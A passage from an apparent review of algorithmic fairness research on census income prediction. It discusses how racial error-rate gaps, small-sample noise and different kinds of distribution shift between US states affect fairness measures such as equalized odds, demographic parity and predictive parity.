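Fairness corrections did not prevent the loss of accuracy either. Liu and colleagues applied five of them to XGBoost, and four stayed within about 1.5 points of the uncorrected model in both the source and target states for all three pairs. The fifth, the threshold method, was about four points less accurate than the uncorrected model in California but more accurate in Puerto Rico. For the census tasks, the corrections addressed differences between men and women, so the results do not show what a correction for race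 would do. Liu and colleagues reported only the corrected models' accuracy, not whether the gaps between men and women stayed small in the target state.

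## Errors by racial group when a state's model is used elsewhere

A model that loses five points of accuracy in a new state may make most of its extra mistakes about one racial group. Ghodsi and colleagues measured racial gaps in error rates for the income task across the country. Models trained in a single state typically had larger gaps than a national model, and a fairness correction reduced the gaps without removing them. The study has several weaknesses, and some of its smallest and largest gaps probably have little to do with fairness.

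### Fifty-two models and one score

Ghodsi and colleagues analysed how similar the states are and trained 52 models on the 2019 survey records: one for each of the 50 states, one for Puerto Rico, and a national model on data from all of them. They tested each of the 51 local models in the other 50 places, for a total of 2,550 source-target pairs. They also tested the national model in individual states.

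For each test, Ghodsi and colleagues added the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates, first between White and Black people and then between White and Other people. For White and Black people, the two gaps are:

- false positive gap: | P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, White) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, Black) |
- false negative gap: | P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, White) − P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, Black) |

Suppose a model wrongly labels 10% of White lower earners and 6% of Black lower earners as high earners. It also misses 40% of White high earners and 55% of Black high earners. The gaps are 0.04 and 0.15, which add up to a score of 0.19.

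The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. A model that missed 55% of White high earners and 40% of Black ones would have the same false negative gap as one with those rates reversed, so the score does not show which group a model disadvantages.

Each local model has 50 results, one for each target, and Ghodsi and colleagues plotted the median of these. If the median is 0.19, the gap is at least that large in half of the targets. One unusual target cannot distort the median, but the median does not show the worst cases. A model with a gap of 0.2 in its worst state can have the same median as one with a gap of 0.8. Every target counts equally, so Montana, with 20 Black workers in the data, has as much influence as California, with about 8,500.

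### Gaps before any correction

The local models typically had larger gaps than the national model. The group that fared most differently from White people was the "Other" group under the local models and Black people under the national model.

The paper charts the medians without giving their values in the text, but an earlier result indicates how large a gap to expect. Ding and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on the national 2018 data, and the model correctly identified 66.5% of White high earners and 51.7% of Black ones, a false negative gap of 0.148 without any transfer to another state. The gap was 0.115 on their reconstruction of the 1994 data, so the newer and much larger dataset (about 1.6 million records instead of 49,531) did not reduce it.

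Ghodsi and colleagues did not print results for any model in its own state, so if a model trained in Ohio has a gap of 0.2 in a typical target state, it may have had the same gap in Ohio. The study compares local models tested in other states with a national model trained on data from every state. The difference between them could come from testing the local models in a new state or from the amount of training data, since Vermont's model was trained on at most 3,770 records and the national model on well over a million. Testing each model on unused records from its own state would help to separate these explanations, as would training national models on samples no larger than a single state's.

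Ding and colleagues compared models' results in their training states with their results in other states. They focused on demographic parity, where the gap could widen or narrow when a model was used in another state, and reported similar results for their other fairness measures.

### Gaps after a correction

Ghodsi and colleagues then retrained the models with two corrections at once, reweighing and the prejudice remover. The gaps shrank overall but remained in the local models, and the effect varied by state and by racial group.

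When Ghodsi and colleagues tested the corrected national model in individual states, a few gaps between White and Black people remained large in two of them. One was Montana, but the other is unclear because the paper calls it Missouri in one section and "MS", the postal code for Mississippi, in the next. Mississippi has about 3,900 Black workers in the data, so a large gap there would be hard to dismiss as chance. The same is probably true of Missouri, but a large gap in Montana could be chance.

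The remaining gaps are not surprising, because the corrections target demographic parity while the score measures equalized odds. Reweighing makes race and income unrelated in the training data, and the prejudice remover pushes the predictions towards being unrelated to race. In an invented example, 45% of White people and 30% of Black people are high earners, and a correction gradually gives Black people more positive predictions.

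| | Positive predictions | False positive rate | False negative rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 39.75% | 15% | 30% | |
| Black people, no correction | 23.5% | 10% | 45% | 0.20 |
| Black people, partial correction | 31.5% | 15% | 30% | 0 |
| Black people, full demographic parity | 39.75% | 22.5% | 20% | 0.175 |

The partial correction happens to remove the error gaps. The full correction meets its target but brings back most of the error gap in the opposite direction. The right amount of correction depends on the base rates and on how strongly the developer sets the penalty, so one setting could easily be too weak for some pairs of states and too strong for others.

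### Why Puerto Rico's model has a small gap

Puerto Rico's model had a small gap because it labeled almost everyone a low earner. Only about 12% of the working people in its training data earned more than $50,000.

A model that always predicts "no" has a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100% in every group, because it never labels a lower earner as a high earner and misses every high earner. Both gaps between groups are zero, so the model satisfies equalized odds even though it is useless. Similarly, if a model that occasionally predicts "yes" recognises no more than 5% of the high earners in any group, its false negative gap cannot be larger than 0.05.

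Accuracy figures would reveal this. Always predicting "no" is right for about 49% of workers in Maryland, where a reasonable model should do far better. But Ghodsi and colleagues reported no accuracy figures, so a reader cannot tell which other models have small gaps because they predict "yes" too rarely. Models from Arkansas and Mississippi, where 28% of workers are high earners, may also do this in richer states, though less drastically. Accuracy figures are needed to judge the corrected models too, because a correction can shrink the gaps by making predictions better for one group or worse for another.

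The type of model used in the study is also somewhat unclear. Ghodsi and colleagues call their classifier linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a yes or no. They may have meant logistic regression, the method the prejudice remover was originally added to, or they may have used a cut-off to turn the output of a linear regression into a yes or no.

Either model would be fairly simple, adding up a fixed contribution from each feature. Unless the developer adds combined features, such a model cannot learn that a degree raises the chance of a high income more in one racial group than in another. Some of the gaps could therefore come from this limitation. Gradient-boosted trees can learn such combinations, so their gaps might have been different.

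### What twenty people can show

Montana's 20 Black workers are too few to measure an error rate precisely. If a model's true error rate for a group is p and the group has n people, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an error rate of 0.3 and 20 people, this is √(0.21/20), or about 0.10, so the measured rate would often be 0.2 or 0.4 by chance.

The false negative rate is even less certain because it depends only on the high earners, and there are perhaps six of them. Each one the model misses raises the measured rate by about 17 percentage points. If the model missed two of the six, the standard error would be about 0.19, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 78%.

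The table makes the same calculation for other places, again with an error rate of 0.3 and the state's overall share of high earners.

| Place | Black workers | Standard error, all | Estimated high earners | Standard error, high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | 20 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.19 |
| Vermont | 38 | 0.07 | 14 | 0.12 |
| Hawaii | 142 | 0.04 | 60 | 0.06 |
| Arkansas | 1,544 | 0.01 | 432 | 0.02 |
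| Mississippi | 3,937 | 0.01 | 1,102 | 0.01 |
| California | 8,538 | 0.005 | 3,757 | 0.01 |

The real standard errors are probably somewhat larger in most states, because Black workers are usually less likely than average to be high earners. They would be even larger if only part of a state's records were available for testing.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that this kind of noise makes common measures of differences between groups too high on average, especially when some groups are small. This happens because the measured size of a gap cannot be negative. If two groups have the same true error rate, chance will almost always make their measured rates differ, and a difference in either direction counts as a gap.

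Lum and colleagues derived an exact formula for the variance between groups. For two groups it reduces to a simple statement about the measured gap d, the true gap δ, and the standard errors of the White and Black error rates:

E[d²] = δ² + σ²(White) + σ²(Black)

In Montana, the standard error is negligible for White workers, of whom there are about 5,100, but large for Black workers, of whom there are only 20. Suppose a model has false negative and false positive rates of 30% in both groups, so the true gaps are zero. With six Black high earners and 14 Black lower earners, chance alone would produce an average false negative gap of about 0.15 and an average false positive gap of about 0.10, giving an average score of 0.25.

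This problem has fairly little effect on the medians for the local models, since Montana is only one of their 50 targets, although every state with few Black workers pushes the median up a little. The national model's result in Montana is measured on that state alone, so the large gap that remained there after correction is weak evidence.

Montana is also a difficult source state. Researchers can measure its model's errors precisely by testing it on thousands of Black workers elsewhere, but the model had only 20 Black workers to learn from. Reweighing makes this worse because the strength of its correction would depend on a handful of people. If race and income were unrelated, about 6.4 of the 20 would be high earners. If the sample happened to include four high earners, each would receive a weight of 1.6, and if it included eight, each would receive 0.8.

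Lum and colleagues propose a corrected estimate that subtracts the expected noise. On the old Adult data, the ordinary measures indicated statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not. They also found that bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, adds more noise and produces intervals that miss the true value far too often. Leaving out small groups would avoid the problem but exclude people who may already be marginalised. For census data, a better option is to combine survey years. Five years of records would include about 100 Black workers from Montana, and the standard error for the high earners among them would fall from 0.19 to about 0.08.

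### A comparison with results at home

Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures*, include the kind of home-state comparison that Ghodsi and colleagues left out, though for the public insurance task. They trained models on 20,000 Californians and tested them on 5,000 other Californians and 5,000 people from each of seven other states, repeating this 100 times with new samples.

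The table gives their results for a support vector machine with no fairness correction, across five groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Other. The ratio compares the two groups whose results differ most, and a ratio of 1 means their results are equal. The last column counts the runs in which a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all five groups have the same true positive rate.

| Tested in | Average ratio | Rejections in 100 runs |
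|---|---|---|
| California | 0.74 | 21 |
| Florida | 0.70 | 10 |
| Arizona | 0.73 | 14 |
| Texas | 0.75 | 5 |
| Illinois | 0.75 | 22 |
| Massachusetts | 0.76 | 6 |
| Georgia | 0.77 | 7 |
| New York | 0.79 | 3 |

The ratio between racial groups was closer to equality in five of the seven other states than in California, the training state, and only Florida was clearly worse. The ratio between men and women was 0.94 in California and between 0.93 and 0.96 elsewhere.

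The last column illustrates the problem that Lum and colleagues describe. New York's ratio of 0.79 looks like a substantial gap, but the test rejected equal rates there in only three of 100 runs, and it would do so in about five even if the rates were equal. With five groups, some of them small, the ratio between the two extremes will usually be well below 1 by chance. The groups' rates in New York could still differ, because a sample of 5,000 may include too few people from the smaller groups to detect a real difference. The evidence for a gap is strongest in Illinois and in California itself.

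California is large and varied, so models trained there may transfer better to other states than models trained in Montana or Vermont. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the gaps in Ghodsi and colleagues' study first appeared when the models were used outside the state they were trained on.

### Seven categories in one group

The merged "Other" group includes "some other race", which many Hispanic people choose. Averages for such a group can hide large differences. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) used finer categories for the income task in California, with Hispanic people of any race as a separate group. The share of high earners was 44.9% among Asian people, 37.4% among multiracial people, and 20.0% among Hispanic people. It was 30.4% in a small remaining group of American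 Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, compared with 50.4% among White people and 32.7% among Black people.

A merged group can therefore have a different base rate in another state even if the rate for each of its parts is the same. At these Californian rates, 43% of a group that was 90% Asian and 10% from the small remaining group would be high earners, compared with 32% if the proportions were reversed.

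This may explain why the local models' larger gap was between White and Other people, since each model learned from only one state's mixture. The national model learns from an average of all the mixtures, so its largest gap could be between White and Black people, whose base rates differ nationally. Ghodsi and colleagues did not test this explanation. Doing so would require separate results for the larger categories within "Other".

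Merging racial groups can also hide errors. If a model misses 35% of Asian high earners and 60% of Native Hawaiian ones, the combined rate will be near 35% in a state where most of the merged group is Asian.

### Unequal errors from the best possible model

Even a precisely measured gap does not show that a model is faulty. Pfohl and colleagues explain why by considering the best possible model, which predicts the true chance of the outcome for every combination of features. It can still make mistakes, because people with the same features have different incomes, and its error rates usually differ between groups.

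Suppose there are only two kinds of job. In the first, 80% of workers earn more than $50,000, and in the second, 20% do. These rates are the same for groups A and B, but half of group A has the first kind of job, and only a fifth of group B does. The best possible model predicts that everyone in the first kind of job earns more than $50,000 and that no one in the second does.

| Out of 100 people in each group | Group A | Group B |
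|---|---|---|
| In the first kind of job (all predicted "yes") | 50 | 20 |
| High earners in the first kind of job | 40 | 16 |
| High earners in the second kind of job | 10 | 16 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |
| Positive predictions that are right | 80% | 80% |

The model misses 10 of the 50 high earners in group A and 16 of the 32 in group B. Ghodsi and colleagues' score would be about 0.44, a large gap. Yet no model that uses only people's jobs could be more accurate for either group, and a positive prediction is equally reliable in both. The model misses more high earners in group B because more of them work in jobs where high pay is unusual.

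A developer could equalise the error rates only by making less accurate predictions for some people. More data would not help, because the model's predictions already use the true probabilities. Discussing the national gap of 0.148, Ding and colleagues note that better data in image recognition can push errors towards zero for every group, which also closes the gaps. Income is much harder to predict from ten survey answers, so some errors will remain, and a developer has to decide how to distribute them among the groups.

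Pfohl and colleagues studied six ways groups can differ. The best possible model is certain to have equal error rates across groups in only one of them. In that case, the groups have different shares of high earners, but high earners have the same mix of features in both groups, and so do lower earners. The model must also make its predictions without using a person's group. The standard income task does not meet this last condition, because race is one of its ten features.

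They also propose a check for whether differences in features explain a gap. For each group, an analyst weights the records of the whole population so that its mix of features matches that group's mix, and then compares the error rates. For a performance measure m and a group a, the remaining difference is:

T(a) = E[m | A = a] − M(a)

M(a) is the weighted average of m over the population. Each person's weight is proportional to the estimated probability that someone with their features belongs to group a.

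In the example above, the analyst would weight the population so that 20% of people had the first kind of job, as in group B. The true positive rate in this weighted population is 50%, the same as in group B, so the difference in jobs explains the whole gap. If the model had a fault and predicted "no" for half the people in group B with the first kind of job, the true positive rate would be 25% in group B and about 43% in the weighted population. That gap of about 18 points would be a reason to examine how the model treats group B.

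Pfohl and colleagues applied the check to about 950,000 Californian records for the income task. Differences in features explained more of the gaps than they did on the public insurance task. Giving the model each person's race or ethnicity improved its income predictions only slightly, whereas it had helped nearly every group on the insurance task. The one clear exception on the income task was the "Other" group of 8,910 people, for whom a model without race data gave inaccurate probabilities. Adding race as a feature did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group may have been too small a part of the combined data for one model to learn about it properly.

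These results cover only California, so they do not show what caused the gaps when Ghodsi and colleagues used models from one state in another. A gap in Maryland for a model trained on Mississippi data could arise because Black and White workers in Maryland have different jobs, because the model learned Mississippi's pay levels, or because it is wrong about one group in particular. Applying the check to Maryland records would help identify the first cause.

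The check has limits too. It assumes that the records represent the population and that the recorded outcomes are right. It also assumes that the goal is accurate prediction for each group, which may not be so when the incomes themselves reflect discrimination. And it can pass a very bad model. A model that predicts "no" for everyone, as Puerto Rico's nearly does, would pass because its true positive rate is zero in every group and in every weighted population.

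## Why a fairness measure can hold in one state and fail in another

Someone who tests a model for equal opportunity in one state and relies on the result in another is making an argument with three premises:

1. In the source state, the model recognises the same share of high earners in each group.
2. The model gives the same prediction to the same record in both states.
3. Within each group, high earners have the same mix of records in both states.

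A model that recognises the same share of high earners in each group in the source state will also do so in the target state if three conditions hold: the test in the source state is accurate, the model stays the same, and each group's high earners have the same mix of records in both states. The test can mislead when a group is small, as it would with Montana's 20 Black workers. The model stays the same as long as nobody retrains it or moves its thresholds. The third condition is the weakest because it concerns the target state's population, and nobody can check it with source data alone.

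Other fairness measures count different people, so each needs a different assumption in place of the one about high earners.

| Measure | What has to be the same in both states, within each group |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The mix of records among all members |
| Equal opportunity | The mix of records among high earners |
| Equalized odds | The mix among high earners, and the mix among everyone else |
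| Predictive parity | The share of high earners among people with a positive prediction |

These requirements are sufficient but not necessary. Both groups' rates could change by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged, though a developer has no reason to expect that.

A covariate shift normally changes the mix among both all members of a group and its high earners. A group base-rate shift changes only the share of high earners, which alters the mix among all members but not the mix within the high earners or within the other members. A conditional shift can change which members are high earners without changing the mix among all members.

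A change in group proportions breaks none of the requirements. In an example from *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, a model gives positive predictions to 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group grows from nobody to the whole population, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40%, but the gap between the groups is always 40 points. The paper describes group composition as the main driver of bias when models are in use. For the four measures here, composition alone has no effect, so any new gap has to come from changes within groups. (The merged "Other" group is an exception, since its own make-up varies between states.)

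### Base rates and positive predictions

A positive prediction goes either to a high earner whom the model recognises or to someone else whom it mislabels. This gives a formula for each group:

positive prediction rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Predictive parity compares precision, which is the share of positive predictions that are right:

precision = (base rate × true positive rate) / positive prediction rate

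Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in group 1, and rates of 0.7 and 0.3 in group 2. In the source state, 40% of group 1 and 35% of group 2 are high earners. Under a group base-rate shift, those shares are 50% and 25% in the target state. The table shows counts per 1,000 people in each group.

| | Group 1, source | Group 2, source | Group 1, target | Group 2, target |
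|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | 400 | 350 | 500 | 250 |
| High earners with a positive prediction | 320 | 245 | 400 | 175 |
| Other people with a positive prediction | 120 | 195 | 100 | 225 |
| All positive predictions | 440 | 440 | 500 | 400 |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The model satisfies demographic parity exactly in the source state, where it gives positive predictions to 44% of each group. In the target state, it gives them to 50% of one group and 40% of the other. It misses equalized odds by the same amount in both states, with a gap of 0.1 between the groups in each error rate. The gap in precision grows from 0.17 in the source state to 0.36 in the target state.

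### What survives a change in base rates

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) proved general versions of these results in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. Group-conditional prior probability shift is their term for a group base-rate shift. Under this shift, a model's true positive rate and false positive rate for each group are the same in the source and target states. A model that satisfies equal opportunity or equalized odds in the source state therefore also satisfies it in the target state, and a model that violates either criterion violates it by the same amount in both states.

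A model's prediction depends only on a person's features and group. If a group's high earners have the same mix of features in both states, the model must give positive predictions to the same share of them, and the same reasoning applies to the rest of the group. This holds for any thresholds, including separate ones for each group, and even if group proportions also change.

For demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan proved an impossibility result. It is easier to follow with the first formula rearranged:

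positive prediction rate = false positive rate + base rate × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the example, each extra percentage point on the base rate adds 0.6 points to group 1's positive prediction rate and 0.4 points to group 2's. Write Δ for a group's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, and π and π′ for its base rates in the source and target states. If the two groups start with equal positive prediction rates, they stay equal only when

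(π₁′ − π₁) · Δ₁ = (π₂′ − π₂) · Δ₂

There are two ways to meet this condition when base rates change. The model can be useless for both groups, so that Δ is zero and high earners are no more likely than others to receive a positive prediction. Otherwise, the two groups' base rates have to change in exactly the right proportion. In the example, when group 1's base rate rises by 0.10, group 2's would have to rise by 0.15. Both groups would then have a base rate of 0.50, and half of each group would receive a positive prediction.

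Two real states would meet that condition only by coincidence. Even equal changes in both groups' base rates are not enough. If both base rates in the example fell by 23 points (the overall difference between Maryland and Arkansas), 30.2% of group 1 and 34.8% of group 2 would receive positive predictions, so group 2 would now have the higher rate.

(A remark in the paper gives a looser exception, in which the base rates change by the same ratio in each group. This conflicts with the theorem. Raising both base rates in the example by a quarter gives 50% and 43.75%, and the positive prediction rates become 50% and 47.5%.)

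The better a model separates high earners from other people, the more closely its positive prediction rate follows the base rate. This is an awkward consequence of the same formula, as Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. With a perfect model, each group's positive prediction rate equals its base rate, so any change in the difference between base rates changes the demographic parity gap by the same amount. If a model guesses at random, changes in base rates don't affect the gap.

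Asiaee and Aryan also proved that predictive parity survives only in special cases, but they left the main exception as an unspecified nonlinear constraint. It is simpler in terms of odds, which are the chance of something divided by the chance of its opposite:

odds that a positive prediction is right = odds of being a high earner × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

A group base-rate shift does not change the fraction at the end, so if two groups start with equal precision, their precision stays equal only if the shift multiplies both groups' odds of being a high earner by the same number. With the error rates above, base rates of 20% in group 1 and 30% in group 2 give both groups a precision of 50%. Doubling both groups' odds raises the base rates to 33% and 46%, and precision rises to 67% in both. But if only group 1's base rate rises, to 30%, precision is 63% in group 1 and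 50% in group 2.

Pfohl and colleagues have a related result about scores. If a person's chance of being included in the source data depends only on the outcome, this selection multiplies every group's odds of the outcome by the same number. The best possible model for the source data then gives scores that are wrong as probabilities in the target population, but a given score still corresponds to the same chance of the outcome in every group.

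Asiaee and Aryan tested their formulas on artificial data. The equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 however much the base rates changed, while the demographic parity gap grew from almost zero to over 0.2. They also resampled the old Adult dataset to give men and women chosen base rates. An uncorrected model had a demographic parity gap of 0.149 when the base rates were 20% and 25%, and 0.216 when they were 8% and 45%. With equal error rates, a five-point difference in base rates could produce a gap of at most 0.05, so most of the 0.149 must come from unequal error rates. These tests confirm the algebra, but they don't show that real populations differ in this way, because the researchers created the shift themselves.

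### When the mix of jobs changes

Covariate shift breaks equal opportunity as well as demographic parity. Suppose a model gives positive predictions only to managers. In both groups and both states, 80% of managers and 20% of other workers are high earners.

In the source state, 40% of each group are managers. Out of every 100 people in a group, 32 of the 40 managers and 12 of the 60 others are high earners. The model correctly labels 32 of the 44 high earners, or 73%.

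In the target state, group 1 is the same as in the source state, but only 20% of group 2 are managers. The model predicts a high income for only 16 of group 2's 32 high earners, as with group B in the earlier example of two kinds of job. The groups' true positive rates were equal in the source state and are now 23 percentage points apart, even though a manager has the same chance of a high income everywhere. Precision is still 80% in both groups.

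Bayes' rule gives the general reason:

P(X | Y = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | X, A) · P(X | A) / P(Y = 1 | A)

Covariate shift changes the mix of features in a group, P(X | A), but not the probability that a group member with given features is a high earner, P(Y = 1 | X, A). The mix of features among the group's high earners therefore normally changes too.

Precision survived in this example only because everyone with a positive prediction had the same chance of being a high earner. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), a critique of formal fairness definitions, makes the general point that precision and the false positive rate depend on how chances are spread within a group. Suppose a model gives a positive prediction to everyone whose chance r of a high income is at least some threshold t. Then, within each group:

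- true positive rate = E[r · 1(r ≥ t)] / E[r]
- false positive rate = E[(1 − r) · 1(r ≥ t)] / E[1 − r]
- precision = E[r | r ≥ t]

Here E is the average over the group, and 1(r ≥ t) is 1 for people at or above the threshold and 0 for everyone else. All three quantities depend on the full distribution of r above the threshold, and the two error rates also depend on people below it.

If a model gave positive predictions to managers, 80% of whom were high earners, and to nurses, 60% of whom were, its precision would be 75% for a group of 30 managers and 10 nurses. For a group of 10 managers and 30 nurses, it would be 65%. Predictive parity could therefore hold in one state and fail in another even if the share of high earners in each occupation were the same in both.

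Scores are more robust to covariate shift than yes-or-no predictions. If a model gives each person's true chance of the outcome, a score of 0.7 still means a 70% chance after the shift. This agrees with Pfohl and colleagues' analysis of data in which inclusion depends only on features or group. However, the model must have learned the right chance for every kind of person, including kinds that are rare in the source state.

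### When the same job pays differently

The share of managers could instead stay at 40% in both groups and both states, while the share of managers who are high earners changes. In the target state, only 50% of group 2's managers are high earners, while group 1 stays as it was.

The model still gives positive predictions to 40% of each group, so demographic parity holds. But group 2 has 32 high earners, of whom 20 are managers and 12 are other workers, and the model correctly classifies only the 20 managers. Precision in group 2 falls to 50%.

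The table compares this with the covariate shift and with a group base-rate shift from the same starting point. In all three target states, group 2's base rate falls from 44% to 32%.

| Group 2 | Base rate | Positive predictions | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source state | 44% | 40% | 73% | 14% | 80% |
| Covariate shift (fewer managers) | 32% | 20% | 50% | 6% | 80% |
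| Conditional shift (managers less often high earners) | 32% | 40% | 63% | 29% | 50% |
| Group base-rate shift | 32% | 33% | 73% | 14% | 71% |

Group 1 keeps the source state's figures throughout, so any change in group 2's figures creates a new gap between the groups. In this example, covariate shift preserves precision, conditional shift preserves the rate of positive predictions, and group base-rate shift preserves both error rates. A developer who knew only that group 2's base rate had fallen by 12 points could not tell which fairness measures still held.

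Records without incomes would not show the cause either. Suppose the developer finds that 33% of group 2 are managers in the target state. Two explanations fit this finding equally well. If managers and other workers are each as likely to be high earners as before, about 40% of the group are high earners, the model identifies 66% of them, and its precision is 80%. If the cause is a group base-rate shift, 32% are high earners, the model identifies 73% of them, and its precision is 71%.

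A conditional shift can change a fairness gap even when it affects both groups in the same way. Suppose 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 are managers, so the true positive rates are 73% and 50%. If the chance of a high income falls from 20% to 10% for non-managers in both groups, the rates become 84% and 67%. The gap shrinks from 23 points to about 18 because non-managers made up a larger share of group 2's high earners. Racial gaps could change in this way in a state where clerical work pays less, even if employers there paid every race equally for the same job.

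### Independence conditions for each measure

Researchers often write these requirements as statements of independence. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) lists conditions under which a model's error and two of its fairness gaps stay the same. S is the population a record comes from (0 for the source, 1 for the target), and V is the set of features the model uses. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and whatever follows the vertical bar is held fixed.

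- prediction error among people with the same features: Y ⊥ S | V
- demographic parity gap: V ⊥ S | A
- equalized odds gap: V ⊥ S | Y, A

The demographic parity condition, for example, means that Black workers have the same mix of features in both states, and so do White workers. For equalized odds, this must be true separately for high earners and lower earners in each group. Even when the condition on error holds, a covariate shift can lower overall accuracy.

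The two fairness conditions come from Singh, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, who also give one for equal opportunity:

- equal opportunity gap: V ⊥ S | Y = 1, A

This is weaker than the condition for equalized odds, because lower earners' features are free to change. Neither paper gives a condition for predictive parity. One follows directly from the definition:

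- predictive parity gap: Y ⊥ S | Ŷ = 1, A

The condition for predictive parity depends on the model's predictions as well as the two populations, so it can hold for one model and fail for another even when the two states are the same. This happened in the example when the model began to include nurses.

A developer who wants several guarantees at once has very little room. Consider a model that uses every recorded feature and each person's group, and suppose that the conditions for error and equalized odds both hold. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

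odds(Y = 1 | X, A) = odds(Y = 1 | A) · P(X | Y = 1, A) / P(X | Y = 0, A)

The condition on error fixes the left side of the equation, and equalized odds fixes the fraction on the right. The base-rate odds within each group are therefore fixed too, so the two states can differ only in their group proportions.

Singh and colleagues partly address this problem by leaving out some features. In their example of diagnosing flu, some clinics take patients' temperatures while others rely on patients' own reports. A model that uses temperature would depend on the clinic, so they use only age group and exposure risk. Their approach requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and it does not work when the direct causes of the outcome change. Local pay levels are presumably a direct cause of income, so dropping features such as occupation would not remove their effect.

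Singh and colleagues note that only the demographic parity condition can be tested without outcomes from the target population. A developer could instead check demographic parity directly by running the model on the new state's records and counting the positive predictions in each group. Checking any of the other measures requires knowing people's incomes.

Schrouff and colleagues studied two medical models, using outcomes from the source and target populations to find out what had changed. For each variable, they weighted the records so that its presumed causes had the same distribution in both populations, then compared the variable's averages.

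One model identified skin conditions from photographs and patient information. The largest difference in its accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American data it came from and 12.86 points on patients in Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, and among people of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories of skin condition were significantly more or less common than in the American data. Photographs of patients with the same condition, age and sex also differed between the two datasets. None of the three conditions for error, demographic parity and equalized odds held.

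Schrouff and colleagues' other model predicted long stays in intensive care. When they moved it from general units to specialist heart units, the difference in accuracy between men and women rose from 1% to 2.7%. The patients in the two settings differed in age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments. Schrouff and colleagues think the reason for admission, which was not among the model's inputs, explains most of these differences. Local pay or prices play a similar role in the income task.

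### Which kind of shift fits real states

The table summarizes the consequences of each kind of shift. "Holds" means that a model that satisfies the measure in the source state must also satisfy it in the target state.

| Kind of shift | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group proportions only | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Group base-rate shift | Can fail | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
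| Covariate shift | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail, but holds if everyone with a positive prediction has the same chance of the outcome |
| Conditional shift, with the same mix of features in each group | Holds | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Several kinds at once | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

Group proportions alone cannot explain the differences between states. Maryland has far more high earners than Arkansas. If only the proportions differed, Maryland would probably have fewer, because the Black share of its records is about twice as large and Black workers are usually less likely than White workers to be high earners.

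A group base-rate shift is the most convenient assumption for anyone relying on equalized odds, but it fits the income task poorly. Asiaee and Aryan consider it most plausible when baseline risk changes but the relationship between features and outcomes does not. For example, if an infection becomes more common in one region, infected people there will probably have much the same symptoms as infected people elsewhere, because the disease produces the symptoms. Income works the other way round, because people's education, occupation and hours help determine what they earn.

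The fixed $50,000 threshold makes the assumption even less likely to hold. Suppose a group of 100 people has 20 doctors, 40 teachers and 40 cashiers in both states. All of the doctors and none of the cashiers earn above the threshold in either state, but 30 of the teachers do in the better-paid state and only 10 in the other. A model that gives positive predictions to doctors and teachers has a false positive rate of 20% in the first state (10 teachers out of 50 lower earners) and 43% in the second (30 out of 70). The second state has a lower base rate, but it also has a different mix of people below the threshold, with three times as many teachers. If another group had fewer teachers, its false positive rate would change by a different amount, and a gap could open between the groups.

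That leaves covariate shift and conditional shift, and the evidence on these two appears to conflict. Chen and colleagues used a statistical test to score how much each variable shifts between populations. They ran it on about 1.6 million census records from the fifty states, using the income task with men and women as the groups. Between states, the scores were 0.255 for race, 0.036 for working hours and 0.027 for class of worker, but only 0.00013 for income above $50,000. They therefore treated the differences between states as approximately a covariate shift. However, Liu and colleagues found that conditional shift causes most of the accuracy lost between states.

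The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. A feature's distribution can change a great deal without making people's incomes harder to predict. A modest difference in pay for a common job, however, can make many predictions wrong. Race had by far the highest score, but when the groups being compared are racial, a different racial mix changes only the group proportions, which affects none of the four measures. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore weaker evidence for a harmful covariate shift than it appears from the scores, at least for racial groups.

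Changes over time had the opposite pattern in the same test. Between 2014 and 2018, income within a state scored about 0.1, while every feature scored below 0.01. A likely reason is that wages rose over those four years while the threshold stayed at $50,000. Chen and colleagues treated the change as a group base-rate shift, under which equalized odds would be safe. But general wage growth moves people across the threshold, like the teachers in the example, so the records of high earners probably changed as well.

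Most pairs of states therefore probably belong in the last row, where both covariate and conditional shifts occur. No measure is guaranteed to hold there, but a measure can nearly hold if the relevant shift is small. For example, predictive parity might change little between two states that have different industries but similar pay. If the states have similar workforces but different pay, demographic parity would probably be the more stable measure.

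Researchers could replace these guesses with measurements, because the census records include incomes for every state. They could compare the features of Black and White high earners, and of Black and White lower earners, between any two states. They could also compare the chance of a high income for people of the same race, job and education. Chen and colleagues' test divided people by sex, and Liu and colleagues measured the effect on overall accuracy, so neither result shows which row is closest when the groups are racial.

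## Whether fairness corrections still work in a new state

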